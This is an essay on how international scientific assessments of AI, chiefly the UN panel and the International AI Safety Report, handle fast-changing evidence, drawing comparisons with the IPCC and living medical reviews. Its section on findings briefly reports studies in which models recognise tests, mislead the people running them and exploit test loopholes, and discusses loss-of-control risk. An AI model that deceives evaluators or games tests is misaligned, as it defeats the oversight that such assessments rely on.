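The paper uses some sea-level data downloaded on 11 March 2026. It was submitted on 14 April and published on 11 June, after eight weeks of revision and review by three reviewers. Its total for greenhouse gas emissions still stops at 2024, because the data for some gases take longer to arrive.

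They manage this by leaving out most of what the IPCC does. They follow methods that the Sixth Assessment had already examined, and say they don't consider fundamentally different ones or try to match its breadth. For example, they don't settle why the energy imbalance is growing faster than they expected. They list possible reasons, including observational errors, a change in clouds and a climate more sensitive to greenhouse gases than scientists thought. A government that wants to know which reason is right will have to wait for further research, and probably for the next full assessment.

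Keeping yearly figures comparable requires recalculating earlier values when data or methods change. Forster and colleagues found that average emissions rose from 53.5 billion tonnes a year in 2010 to 2019 to 54.6 billion in 2015 to 2024. They had recalculated the earlier decade with revised data and methods. The IPCC's original figure for that decade was 55.9 billion, so comparing it with the new figure would have wrongly suggested a fall. About 100 billion of the 370 billion tonnes by which the carbon budget shrank also came from changes to the model and scenarios behind it, rather than from emissions. Readers could easily mistake such changes in method for changes in the climate without the explanations the paper prints next to the figures.

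Sometimes the authors also replace a dataset with one that is updated more often. For the hottest days on land, they replaced the IPCC's source so that the figure can come out every year, and they report that the change adds only 0.01°C to the estimate.

Yearly updates of this kind need stable measures. Thermometers still work as the climate warms, and a tonne of carbon dioxide in 2026 is the same as a tonne in 1990. Many of the most-cited measures of AI become less useful as models improve. The best models now solve most of FrontierMath, the mathematics test, so it can show little further progress. Researchers can write a harder test, but to keep a continuous series they also have to run the old models on it, and companies often withdraw old models. Some other AI measures are more stable, such as the computing power in large data centres or the employment of young workers in jobs exposed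 to AI. A panel could update those every year in much the same way, though they are less informative about what the newest models can do.

The climate papers also depend on outside money. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts pays the University of Leeds to coordinate the work, which uses more than 40 global datasets. Forster and colleagues warn that budget cuts threaten several American satellite missions and much of the system that measures ocean heat. If those measurements stop, the indicators that rely on them will stop too.

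### How soon medical reviews go out of date

Medicine has the best evidence on how long a review stays correct. *How quickly do systematic reviews go out of date?* (Shojania, Sampson and colleagues, 2007) examined 100 systematic reviews of drugs, devices and procedures published between 1995 and 2005. The typical review combined 13 studies with about 2,700 participants. The team searched for newer trials and looked for signs that each review needed updating.

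They decided beforehand what would count as a sign. There was a numerical sign if adding the new trials made a main result, or any result on deaths, gain or lose statistical significance, or changed the size of the effect by at least half. Other signs needed judgement, such as evidence of a new harm or the arrival of a better treatment.

Of the 100 reviews, 57 showed such a sign. The median time before one appeared was 5.5 years (95% confidence interval 4.6 to 7.6 years), but the times varied widely. The sign appeared within two years of publication for 23 reviews and within one year for 15. For seven, it was already there on the day the review came out.

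Systematic reviews are slow to appear. In a sample of 300 reviews from 2009 to 2011, *Are systematic reviews up-to-date at the time of publication?* found a median of 8.0 months between the last literature search and publication, and the slowest took almost four years. Only 47% of the reviews gave the search date in the abstract, so readers of the others may assume that the evidence is as recent as the publication date.

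Shojania and colleagues also tried to predict which reviews would go out of date fastest. At any given time, cardiovascular reviews were about three times as likely to need updating as the others. Reviews whose original studies disagreed with each other were about twice as likely to need it, and those with more than 13 studies were about half as likely. But none of these features reliably predicted which reviews would need updating within two years. Cochrane, an international network that publishes systematic reviews, recommended an update every two years at the time, which would have been too late for 23 reviews in this sample and too early for the other 77.

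Another study makes the problem look smaller. *Time-to-update of systematic reviews relative to the availability of new evidence* followed 682 reviews that Cochrane published in 2010. By June 2017 their authors had updated 43% of them. Among the updates, 204 had a combined estimate for the main outcome, and only eight of those changed their conclusion. In 111 of the 204, the authors had added no new trial to that estimate.

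These results conflict less than they seem to. A review can show a sign of ageing without its conclusion reversing, for instance when a new trial pushes a borderline result just past the threshold for significance. The samples also differ, since Shojania's reviews came from *ACP Journal Club*, which selects research that matters to practising doctors, whereas the Cochrane sample included subjects that nobody was studying any more. So most updates probably change little and a few change a great deal, but nobody can tell in advance which ones will.

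### Living reviews

In a living review, researchers keep looking for new studies and update the review whenever an important one appears. They first decide how often to search, perhaps monthly, or weekly in an emergency, and write down what will trigger a new analysis. Some teams add each new trial as soon as they find it, while others wait until the new trials could plausibly change the result or how far people should trust it. If a search finds nothing important, they change only the date of the last search. When they change the findings, they publish a numbered and dated version and keep the old ones, so that a doctor can see what the advice was on a given day.

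Watching for new evidence takes much less work than redoing a review. Shojania's team tested five ways of searching for new trials. The best combination found most of the important evidence and left only about 71 new records per review to read. By contrast, *Systematic online living evidence summaries* describes a full search, run three years after a review of animal models of nerve pain, that returned 11,000 new publications to sort through. Such an update can take as much work as the original review. In *A surveillance system to assess the need for updating systematic reviews*, Ahmadzai, Newberry and colleagues (2013) tested limited searches on 24 reviews to find out which ones needed a full update.

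Organisations were slow to adopt either approach. Shojania's team surveyed 19 bodies that fund or produce systematic reviews. About 80% rated updating as highly or very highly important, but 68% had no formal policy for it, and about a third said at least half of their reviews were out of date.

Updating a review very often also raises the risk of false positives. If a drug does nothing, a single test at the usual 5% level has a one in 20 chance of wrongly showing an effect. If reviewers repeat the test each time new data arrive and stop at the first positive result, that chance rises to about 14% after five tests and 19% after ten. Statistical methods can correct for this, but reviewers have to plan for them. Trials with positive results also tend to appear sooner than those with negative ones, so an early update can make a treatment look better than it is. An AI panel that updated its findings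 with every new model would face a similar problem, since companies are quicker to publish a model's successes than its failures.

### What happened with COVID-19

The pandemic was the largest test of this method so far. In June 2020 British researchers announced that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, had reduced deaths among the sickest patients in their trial. The World Health Organization (WHO) issued the first version of its living guideline on COVID-19 drugs 11 weeks later, on 2 September, recommending steroids for severe cases. More than a dozen versions followed over the next three years.

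Some versions reversed earlier advice. In November 2020 the WHO advised against giving hospital patients the antiviral drug remdesivir. By September 2022 more trial results had come in, and it advised using the drug for patients with severe but not critical illness. The version numbers let readers see that the 2020 advice was based on earlier evidence and had since been replaced.

The antibody drugs are a closer parallel to AI. The WHO had recommended two antibody treatments based on clinical trials. Then the Omicron variant spread, and laboratory tests indicated that the drugs did not work well against it. In September 2022 the WHO strongly advised against both, without waiting for new trials in patients. The original trials were sound, but they had tested the drugs against earlier variants, which Omicron had since replaced. A study of an AI model can go out of date in the same way when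 the company replaces the model.

Living reviews need a narrow question and an outcome that everyone counts the same way, such as whether a drug reduces deaths within 28 days. Trials of dexamethasone from 2020 and 2022 could be combined because the drug had not changed. Some questions about AI come close, such as whether access to a chatbot helps untrained people complete a laboratory task. Researchers can run randomised trials on that question, and a small team could combine the results as they came out. But the team would have to decide whether to average trials of last year's model with trials of this year's. Only expert judgement can assess the risk of losing control over AI agents, so a living review of that risk would amount to experts revising their opinions more often.

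Living reviews also need people who are paid to keep updating them. In Australia, a coalition of medical bodies started a living guideline on COVID-19 care in the spring of 2020 and at first updated it every week. Staff did the searching, while practising doctors on the guideline panels voted on the recommendations, often on top of full-time work with patients. This workload is sustainable for a few months, but over several years people who worked on such guidelines complained of fatigue, and the work had no natural end. The Australian team stopped updating its guideline in 2023, when the government funding ran out, although people were still catching the disease.

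Nothing about AI as a subject prevents a panel from meeting this last condition, but the panel would need a budget for permanent staff to run the searches and sort the results, because its experts can't do that every week. The UN panel's co-chairs, Bengio and Ressa, both have other jobs.

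## Proposals for an AI panel, 2023 to 2024

Calls for an international scientific panel on AI go back to at least 2018, but the detailed proposals came in 2023 and 2024. Nearly all of them used the IPCC as a starting point. They differed on which parts of it to copy, especially on how much say governments should have.

In July 2023, *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) described a Commission on Frontier AI, an intergovernmental body that would bring experts together to assess the benefits and dangers of advanced AI. Bengio was one of the paper's eleven authors, and five of the others worked for Google DeepMind or OpenAI, one of them as a contractor. Ho and colleagues noted that experts disagreed even about whether AI could cause human extinction. They expected such disagreements to get worse as the technology spread, and thought governments might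 have to act on some risks before any harm appeared. They also warned that a Commission with broad political representation might fail to reach a scientific consensus.

The best-known proposal came out on 19 October 2023, two weeks before the Bletchley summit. *We need an AI equivalent of the IPCC* (2023), a *Financial Times* article by Mustafa Suleyman, who then ran the AI company Inflection, and Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, called for an International Panel on AI Safety (IPAIS). Eight days later, Suleyman, Schmidt and five others, including Dario Amodei of the AI company Anthropic, set out the panel's design principles in *Proposal for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Safety (IPAIS)* (Suleyman, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2023). The proposal limits the panel to safety and security. Researchers would run the panel, which would estimate when AI is likely to reach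 particular technical milestones. The proposal leaves funding and governance for later discussion.

In August 2024 the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, and the Oxford AI Governance Initiative published *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*, which proposed two bodies. An article on the OECD's AI policy site, *How the global community can come together to understand AI's risks*, describes how they would divide the work. The UN would bring governments together to build consensus on the broad policy questions, a process that might be slow. Another organisation would use academic expertise to assess extreme risks from powerful AI systems, publish more often, and pass its findings to the UN.

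The UN took up the fourth proposal. The Secretary-General formed the High-level Advisory Body on AI in October 2023, and its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), recommended a scientific panel. The panel would publish a yearly report, a quarterly digest on how AI could help with development goals such as health and education, and extra reports whenever new risks emerged. Unpaid volunteers who mostly met online would therefore have to produce at least five publications a year, supported by a team of UN staff.

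| | Commission on Frontier AI (Ho and colleagues) | IPAIS (Suleyman and colleagues) | Two bodies (Carnegie and Oxford) | UN scientific panel (UN High-level Advisory Body on AI) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Members | Leading AI experts, with scientists in the majority in working groups | Experts from companies, universities, governments and civil society | UN body: independent scientists and government experts. Second body: academics | 30 to 50 experts from many disciplines, who could rotate during the panel's first 3 to 5 years |
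| Who appoints or runs it | Left open; member states would nominate experts if it followed the IPCC | Left open | The UN runs one, another organisation the other | Governments nominate some candidates and others put themselves forward |
| Research | Could publish research agendas, and might later do research | None of its own, but would help produce missing metrics | Both write assessments | Not necessarily any; would encourage research elsewhere |
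| Subject | Opportunities and risks of advanced AI | Safety and security | UN body: broad policy questions. Second body: extreme risks | Capabilities, opportunities, risks and uncertainties |
| Reports | No schedule | "Regularly" | UN body slower, second body faster | Yearly, with quarterly digests and extra reports |
| Role of governments | Members of the body, kept at a distance from the experts; could approve texts line by line | An audience, with no diplomats in charge | Central to the UN body | Nominate experts and discuss the reports, but don't control the findings |

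### One panel or two

The case for a single broad panel at the UN rests on how many countries the other efforts had left out. The advisory body looked at seven AI initiatives outside the UN, such as the OECD's AI principles and the Bletchley Declaration. Seven rich countries had joined all of them, while 118 countries, including 48 of the 54 in Africa, had joined none. The count slightly overstates the exclusion, because two of the seven initiatives were statements by the G7 and the G20, which most countries cannot join. Still, a panel meant to give every government the same starting point will have trouble if most governments had no part in it.

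Suleyman and colleagues wanted a much narrower panel that would cover safety and security, which they considered the most urgent problem, and leave everything else to other bodies. Ho and colleagues gave a stronger reason to worry about a broad political membership, although they didn't rule one out. Climate science was already a large discipline with its own standards, so an expert nominated by a government for political reasons would still have to deal with a great deal of established evidence. They noted that the IPCC's last physical-science volume drew on 14,000 papers, and that research on the risks of advanced AI had no comparable body of work. In a young field, politically chosen experts have more room to disagree along national lines, and the panel may agree only on statements too vague to be useful.

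The counterargument is that limiting the panel to a narrow subject is also a political choice. A country that builds frontier models may well worry most about losing control of them, while one whose languages the models barely handle may care more about access and jobs. The second country has little reason to support a panel that leaves those issues out.

There is a similar disagreement about independence. In *The science of AI is too important to be left to the scientists*, Hadrien Pouget argued that "scientific independence is often a recipe for political irrelevance". On this view, governments will ignore an assessment unless they take part in it. Oweke, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, accepts that complete isolation has this effect but adds that too much government involvement damages the science. The IPCC's history supports both views. Its authors could hold negotiators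 to findings that governments had approved, but the same governments have failed for three years to agree on when the next reports should come out.

The Carnegie and Oxford proposal uses two bodies, so governments would get a process they take part in, and the scientists working on extreme risks wouldn't have to wait for it. The reason for separating them seems sound, since it is hard to negotiate with nearly 200 governments and publish quickly in one procedure. The drawback is that the two bodies can contradict each other, and a government that dislikes one report can then cite the other. A ministry without AI specialists, the reader that most needs a panel, would also have to reconcile two long reports.

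By September 2024 the two camps were closer than the table suggests. The advisory body wanted its panel to build on work by other organisations, including the scientific report on advanced AI that Britain had commissioned, which became the Safety Report. It was therefore proposing a UN panel alongside one that already existed. That month UN member states committed to a panel, and attention moved to its design. In *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, Morse, Trager and Lall (2025) looked for ways to combine scientific rigour and political legitimacy in a single body. Robert Trager had also co-written the Commission proposal, which expressed doubt that this would work.

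### Whether the panel should test models

Suleyman and Schmidt made the clearest argument for limiting a panel to synthesis. The IPCC does no fundamental research of its own, and they thought this made it a promising model. A panel that stays out of primary research and policy proposals can avoid the conflicts of interest that come with a more active role. They also expected such a panel to be cheap.

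Suppose a panel tests a model and finds that it can help an untrained person plan a cyberattack, while a university team tests the same model and finds that it can't. In its next report, the panel has to say which result is more believable. Even if it judges honestly, the company that made the model can say that the panel was assessing its own work.

Ho and colleagues, however, saw the possibility that there might be too little research to synthesise as one of the Commission's main problems. Their milder remedy was for the Commission to hold conferences, publish lists of questions that need research, and write a shared framework of concepts, as IPBES did for biodiversity. The other was to join it to an AI Safety Project, which they also proposed, modelled on large scientific collaborations such as the physics laboratory CERN. The Project would have its own engineers and computing power, and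 agreements with AI companies for access to their models. Ho and colleagues called the two an obvious pairing, because the Commission could take on research as it grew or the Project could start writing syntheses.

The main difficulty is access to the companies' models. Researchers who can examine a model closely may also be able to copy it or work out how the company built it, so companies have a commercial reason to refuse, and a leak could spread a dangerous system. Ho and colleagues suggested giving researchers only the access their work requires. Testers can look for dangerous abilities by questioning the model through the company's ordinary interface. Researchers who study a model's internal workings need its trained parameters, but they may be able to use an older, less sensitive model. Ho and colleagues also worried that the Project would draw safety researchers away from the companies,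 where they can see new systems being built, and proposed joint appointments to limit this.

These suggestions solve less of the problem than they appear to, because finding out what the newest model can do requires access to that model, and access through an interface depends on the company continuing to allow it. An international testing body would have to negotiate with a handful of companies, nearly all in the United States and China, and each could refuse, whereas a synthesis-only panel can start work without anyone's permission.

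The conflict-of-interest argument is also weaker than it seems. Authors on any expert panel assess their own field, and often their own papers. Some of the ozone panel's authors also take atmospheric measurements, but the panel avoids the worst of the conflict because separate institutions run the measurements and publish them under their own names. An AI panel could do the same if it recruited people from testing institutes and required them to recuse themselves when it assessed their results. It would still have no results from tests that nobody had chosen to run.

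The IPAIS proposal went partly beyond synthesis. The version in the *Financial Times* described the panel as a hub for gathering existing science. Eight days later, Suleyman and colleagues wrote that it should use agreed metrics, help to produce them where none existed, and advance new international benchmarks. They left direct research to a network of safety institutes. Even if the panel ran no tests, helping to design them would not be neutral, because whoever writes a benchmark for dangerous cyber skills decides which skills count as dangerous. The panel would also later have to judge results from a test it had helped to write.

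The proposals sought to fill gaps in the evidence with information from AI companies. Suleyman and Schmidt hoped that a trusted panel would encourage firms to report to it even before any law required it. Under the design principles, the panel should also protect companies' intellectual property so that they feel comfortable sharing details. This could give the panel evidence that no outsider has seen, but it would also leave the panel unable to publish the basis for some of its findings, whereas anyone can look up the studies the IPCC cites.

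### Objections to copying the IPCC

At the end of the Bletchley summit, the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced that a group of governments had agreed to set up an advisory panel modelled on the IPCC. Soon afterwards the Competitive Enterprise Institute, an American free-market think tank, published *Creating An IPCC For AI Would Be A Historic Mistake*. The Institute argued that the IPCC plays down uncertainty and good news, pressures scientists to conform, and lets governments fill the author teams with people who share their views. It also feared that an AI panel could end up approving models before companies may sell them.

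The complaint about author teams is overstated, since governments nominate IPCC authors but the IPCC's Bureau selects them. The complaint about conformity is more serious for AI than for climate. A panel that publishes only what its members broadly agree on will tend to leave out minority views, which are more likely to turn out to be right in a field this young.

None of the four proposals gives a scientific panel the power to approve models, and Suleyman and colleagues explicitly rule out regulatory authority. The Institute's worry still has some merit. If a panel publishes a benchmark and a regulator adopts it as the pass mark, the panel becomes part of the regulatory system without anyone having decided that it should. A panel that only reviews research is less exposed to this risk.

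An opinion piece for Fox News objected to Schmidt's plan on other grounds, arguing that knowledge about AI is spread among so many engineers, users and entrepreneurs that no small group of experts could gather it and plan around it. This is mainly an objection to planning, which a panel that reports what researchers have measured doesn't do, but it also applies to forecasts. Suleyman and Schmidt wanted their panel to tell governments where models might be in three years, and AI companies hold much of the information that would help with such a forecast.

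Some scholars doubt that the IPCC model is working well even for the climate. In *A Model at its Limits*, Bremer and Wagner write that the IPCC arguably faces an identity crisis, because many people inside and outside it see a lasting gap between its enormous scientific effort and what governments do. This criticism challenges the IPAIS proposal's assumption that politicians regulate badly because they don't understand AI. If governments understand the risk but have different interests, a better report will change policy less than the proposal's supporters hope.

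The advisory body wrote that it could learn from the IPCC, IPBES and the UN's committee on atomic radiation, but that none was perfectly suited to AI or should be copied directly. United Nations University's *Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation* (2025) also notes that bodies of this kind vary in structure, although people mostly compare the UN panel to the IPCC. "An IPCC for AI" was always a loose description, since Suleyman and Schmidt borrowed the IPCC's rule against doing research but left out the governments that make it intergovernmental. Several common complaints about the IPCC, such as the fights over wording, therefore don't apply to their proposal.

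### What the UN adopted in 2025

The Global Digital Compact of September 2024 included the advisory body's proposal for a panel. Costa Rica and Spain then led the negotiations, which ended with the resolution of August 2025. The Global Observatory's *Four Ways the International Scientific Panel on AI Should Approach AI Risk* (2025) calls the negotiations an "arduous process".

Much of the original design survived. Minkara (2026), of the UN's information centre in Washington, calls the UN panel the direct product of the advisory body's recommendation. The panel has 40 members, within the 30 to 50 that the advisory body suggested. Members serve for three years, while the advisory body had proposed an initial three to five years for the panel itself. They write a yearly report on opportunities, risks and impacts, so the UN chose the broad scope over the narrow one. Thematic briefs replaced the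 proposed quarterly digests and extra reports.

Candidates could put themselves forward in the open call for members, as the advisory body had suggested. The call drew applications from more than 140 countries, according to TradeArabia. Governments don't approve the reports, so the resolution left out the line-by-line approval procedure that Ho and colleagues had offered as an option. Some critics want firmer guarantees of the panel's independence. According to Tech Policy Press' *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, neither the first report nor the documents on the panel's organisation settle how independent it is from states or industry.

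The UN panel has no mandate to test models or develop benchmarks, and companies have no duty to report to it. A separate meeting, the Global Dialogue, took on the consensus-building among governments that Carnegie and Oxford had in mind for the UN. They had expected the UN's assessment to be the slow one, but the panel finished its first report in 120 days. The separation helps to explain this, because governments did not have to negotiate the text.

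The resolution did not create a second, narrower body, but governments still ended up with two reviews because the Safety Report continued outside the UN. Bengio chairs one and co-chairs the other. This makes the two reports less likely to contradict each other openly, but it also gives governments less reason to treat agreement between them as independent confirmation.

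## The International AI Safety Report

By the time the General Assembly created the UN panel in August 2025, the Safety Report had already come out twice. At the Bletchley summit in November 2023, 30 countries agreed to support an international report on the capabilities and risks of the most advanced AI. As host, the British government commissioned Bengio to lead the work and provided the staff.

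The interim report, *International scientific report on the safety of advanced AI* by Privitera, Besiroglu and colleagues, had 75 contributors and appeared on 17 May 2024, in time for a second summit, held in Seoul. The UK AI Safety Institute (since renamed the AI Security Institute) described it as inspired by the IPCC, although governments don't vote on its text. The first full edition, Bengio's *International AI Safety Report*, had 96 contributors and came out on 29 January 2025, just before a summit in Paris. The second, *International AI Safety Report 2026* by Bengio, Clare and colleagues, followed on 3 February 2026, ahead of a summit in Delhi. It has 220 pages and 1,451 references, about a tenth as many references as the IPCC's last physical-science volume. The team does not seem to have announced a date for a 2027 edition.

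All of these reports cover general-purpose AI, meaning models that can do many kinds of task. They describe what these models can do, what risks they pose and how people can manage those risks, but make no policy recommendations.

### Who writes it and who decides

The chair has more power than anyone at the IPCC. Under the rules in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), the chair sets the scope, picks the writers and has the final say on the content, including the wording.

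The 2026 edition lists 33 writers under the chair. The two lead writers are Stephen Clare, an independent researcher, and Carina Prunkl of the French research institute Inria. Most of the others work at universities, research institutes and think tanks, and none lists a developer of leading AI models as an employer.

Outside specialists comment on early drafts. The team then sends a combined draft to senior advisers, companies, civil society organisations and an advisory panel that governments nominate. Eighteen companies reviewed the 2026 edition, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Zhipu, a Chinese developer, reviewed the 2025 edition, but no leading Chinese developer is listed as a reviewer for 2026.

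Companies that comment on the International AI Safety Report have an interest in softening what it says about their products, but they also know things about their models that nobody else does. The writers decide which comments to accept. The report's rules, unlike the IPCC's, don't require anyone to publish the comments and replies, so readers may have no way to tell whether a company's objection changed a paragraph.

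Governments take part through the Expert Advisory Panel. For the 2026 edition, 29 countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated a member. The UK government's *International AI Safety Report* notice of July 2025 lists both academics and officials, such as a computer science professor for Brazil and the national coordinator for AI for France. The panel meets at least twice per report. It gives technical feedback but doesn't approve the text, and its members are expected to promote the findings at home. In Silicon Republic's *‘The stakes are high’* (2025), Ireland's member, Ciarán Seoighe, described himself as a conduit to Irish AI experts.

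If panel members disagree about the text, the chair and the secretariat try to get them to agree, and the chair decides if they can't. Members then see a near-final version, and any who still object can have their objection printed in a footnote or an appendix. A government that objects can therefore add a note to the report but can't delay it, whereas at the IPCC it can hold up the whole summary. The rules give this option only to panel members, so a writer who is overruled has no formal way to tell readers.

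The British government wrote these rules for the first report and planned to review them before later ones. Its *International AI Safety Report* (2024) notice, last updated in July 2025, still describes the same approach to consensus and dissent.

Under the rules, the writers should also say where experts in the wider field disagree, and why. On jobs, for instance, the 2026 edition says some economists expect new jobs to make up for the losses, while others think automation could greatly reduce employment and wages. The 2025 edition says its contributors "continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major". But a ministry would also want to know whether the experts split evenly or nine to one, because that affects how cautious it should be.

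The secretariat organises the reviews, collects comments and advises the chair on whom to recruit. In 2026 it had nine named staff at the UK AI Security Institute and five at Mila, the AI research institute in Quebec where Bengio is scientific adviser. The UK AI Security Institute's £66 million a year pays for all its work, including more than 100 technical staff, so the report must cost far less.

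The United States did not back the 2026 edition. It had a nominee on the panel for the 2025 edition, and a Commerce Department lawyer was still on the panel list in July 2025. The 2026 list has the same countries except the United States. Bengio confirmed that the American government commented on earlier drafts but declined to put its name to the final version. Its reasons are unclear.

The withdrawal could not stop publication, since no government has to approve the report. But it leaves the home government of most leading developers under less pressure to treat the findings as common ground, though China stayed on the panel.

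### From studies to a finding

The rules allow writers to cite sources that no journal has reviewed, because the field moves too fast to wait for journals. Writers are asked to use "only high-quality sources", but the rules don't define quality, so the writers have to judge each preprint or company document themselves. Asterisks in the citations give readers some help by marking many of the company sources. In the 2026 edition's list of models, for example, the references for GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro all have one.

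Bengio and colleagues usually give a finding on each risk together with what remains unknown. These are some of the findings from their 2026 summary:

| Risk | Finding | Still unknown |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scams, blackmail and fake intimate images | Criminals already use AI for these, and the harm is well documented | How common and how severe the harm is |
| Cyberattacks | An AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software in one competition, and criminal groups use AI | Whether attackers or defenders will gain more |
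| Biological and chemical weapons | Models can give expert-level laboratory instructions, and several developers could not rule out that their models would help novices | How far the difficulty of getting materials and equipment still stops people |
| Jobs | No effect on overall employment so far, but signs of falling demand for early-career workers in some occupations | How large the effects will become |

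Loss of control is harder to assess than any of these, because there are no past cases to count. The International AI Safety Report defines it as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. Without cases to count, the report looks at whether models have the abilities that loss of control would require, such as working for long periods without help.

Much of the evidence on that ability is in the first of two shorter reports, called Key Updates, that the team published in late 2025. In it, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (*International AI Safety Report 2025*, 2025) reported that the time horizon of the best models, at a 50% success rate, had risen from 18 minutes to over two hours in a year. The best models also solved over 60% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, up from about 40% in late 2024.

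They then gave reasons to distrust some of this progress. One analysis found that models reproduced up to 35% of the text of SWE-bench problems word for word, against 18% for similar tasks from other tests. This suggests that the models had memorised some of the problems in training. On a programming test designed to prevent this, the best model without outside tools solved 53% of the medium-difficulty problems and none of the hard ones. The writers concluded that a strong benchmark score doesn't guarantee reliable performance in practical work.

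The International AI Safety Report's October 2025 update said that a small number of studies, mostly in laboratories, had documented models recognising a test and misleading the people running it. The February 2026 report said it had become more common for models to tell tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in the tests. It found that current systems lack the capabilities to cause a loss of control but are improving in relevant areas.

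The evidence on testing makes that finding less secure. The International AI Safety Report warns that tests may miss dangerous abilities if models can tell when they are being tested, and tests are part of the evidence that current models lack those abilities. The finding was still reasonable in February 2026, because agents also made basic errors in ordinary use, where there was no test to recognise. But the summary doesn't give a level of confidence, which an IPCC author would have had to include.

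The Safety Report's rules don't provide for calibrated language. When the Safety Report says that AI "will likely automate a wide range of cognitive tasks", a reader can't tell whether that means a 60% or a 90% chance. A fixed scale would have shown that its claims about loss of control were less certain than its claims about, say, the use of AI in scams, though it would not have reduced the uncertainty about loss of control.

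To assess how AI capabilities may develop, the 2026 edition uses forecasts developed with the Forecasting Research Institute and four OECD scenarios that range from stagnation to faster progress. Bengio described this as new research by the two organisations. It goes slightly beyond reviewing existing work, but the exception seems sensible because governments have to plan for 2030 and the report names the partners whose judgement it relies on.

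The choice of measure can also change what a reader takes away. The 2026 edition says that agents can "reliably complete" some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), a press release issued the same day by the report's Office of the Chair, said that systems could complete some tasks of "multiple hours". Both can be true, because a model that nearly always completes a half-hour task may complete a much longer task half the time. But an official who read only the press release would see a figure several times larger, without a success rate.

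### Results that came after the deadline

Work on the first full edition ended on 5 December 2024. Before it was published eight weeks later, OpenAI shared early test results showing that its new model, o3, did much better than any earlier model on several of the hardest tests of programming, abstract reasoning and scientific reasoning.

Bengio left the chapters unchanged and added a two-page chair's note at the front. Reopening them would probably have meant another round of review and a report too late for the Paris summit. The note included a chart of test scores over time with the o3 results shaded, and in it he admitted that he was one of the experts who had until recently thought a breakthrough on one of the tests was out of reach.

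The results, he wrote, suggested that giving a model more computing power for each problem could overcome some earlier limits, so progress might stay fast or speed up. The extra computing makes models more expensive to use, but the Chinese company DeepSeek had just released a model, R1, that showed researchers were bringing the cost down. He listed the risks that the results could affect, including cyberattacks, biological attacks, job losses and loss of control. He also wrote that there was no public information about how o3 performed in the real world, and nothing to confirm or rule out major new risks. Readers should therefore keep in mind that the report's risk assessments were written before AI gained these abilities.

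The note was a good solution to a problem that any panel with a literature cut-off will face. The chapters alone would have given readers an outdated picture of the best models, and the note added the new results while keeping them apart from the text that reviewers had checked. But readers could not tell from it which of the report's findings would change. It also relied on early results for a model that OpenAI had not released, so most researchers could not test the model themselves.

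In the first Key Update, in October 2025, Bengio wrote that AI was moving "too quickly for a single yearly publication to keep pace", with significant changes sometimes happening within weeks. The team would therefore publish shorter reports between the full editions, on only the areas that had changed most. The second, the November *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) update, covered technical safeguards and risk management.

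The October update returned to the subject of the chair's note. By then many companies had released "reasoning" models like o3, which work through a problem in steps before answering. Several models had reached gold-medal standard on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. But one study had found that reasoning models failed above a certain level of complexity even when they had enough computing power, and another found that rephrasing the questions could lower scores by as much as 65%. Bengio had little more than a company's announcement to go on in January, but by October the team could weigh the models' successes against studies of their failures, which take longer to appear.

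The update had 18 named writers, compared with 33 for the 2026 edition, and the same advisory panel gave technical feedback. Some findings soon needed revising again. In October, for example, the team wrote that headline figures for jobs and wages had changed little. In February it still found no effect on overall employment, but it also reported signs that demand for early-career workers was falling.

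The updates were a useful idea, but their timing made them less useful. Nothing came out between January and October 2025, so a government that wanted to know in June what reasoning models meant for biological risk had only the chair's note. Two updates then appeared within about six weeks, shortly before the 2026 edition's evidence cut-off at the start of December 2025. They probably helped the team prepare that edition, but governments need updates most as the last full report gets old. The team does not seem to have published another since.

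### Scope, authors and the host government

The report's focus on general-purpose AI leaves out many systems that already affect people's lives, such as software built only to recognise faces or score loan applications. The 2025 edition justified this focus by saying that general-purpose AI had advanced particularly fast and that researchers had studied its risks less. The 2026 edition defines general-purpose AI broadly enough to include models such as AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structure of biological molecules, on the grounds that scientists can adapt them to many tasks.

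The 2026 edition covers a narrower range of general-purpose AI risks than the 2025 edition, with eight sections on individual risks instead of 13. It omits the earlier sections on bias, privacy, copyright, the environment, market concentration and the gap between countries in AI research, and adds one on human autonomy. Bengio explained that the report would focus on risks at the frontier of AI capabilities, where uncertainty is high and careful analysis is most useful, and would leave broader social effects to others, including the UN panel.

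That is a reasonable division of labour if the other reviews treat those subjects in equal depth. It is less attractive to countries where few people use AI. The 2026 edition estimates that adoption is probably still below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America, and in his foreword the Indian minister Ashwini Vaishnaw linked AI safety to fair access to computing power and data. In Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026), an interview for the launch, Bengio said that the media and the public give too little attention to the use of AI to build monopolies or keep politicians in power. Dropping the section on market concentration won't help to correct that.

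The choice of writers is also open to question. Nearly all of the 2026 writers who list an employer work in Europe or North America, and the clearest exception is Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI in Beijing. Several work for organisations set up to study the dangers of advanced AI, and may be more inclined than other researchers to think those dangers serious. Five organisations that employ writers, including the Centre for the Governance of AI and SaferAI, are also listed as civil society reviewers. The writers' colleagues may well have done the reviewing, but they are less independent than outside reviewers would be.

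The report's team includes people who disagree with one another about AI's risks. Arvind Narayanan, a senior adviser, and Sayash Kapoor, one of the writers, are known for criticising exaggerated claims about AI, while Geoffrey Hinton, another senior adviser, has warned that it could threaten humanity's survival. Two of the senior advisers are at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Many experts on frontier risks work at a few institutes, so excluding those institutes would lose much of the expertise.

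However, a broad team gives less protection when one person has the final word, and Bengio has strong public views on the dangers of AI. He tries to keep his roles as researcher and chair apart, and in the Transformer interview he made clear when he was speaking as a researcher. Readers still have to trust that he keeps them apart when he settles a dispute over the text. A requirement to publish the main disputes and his reasons would let readers check.

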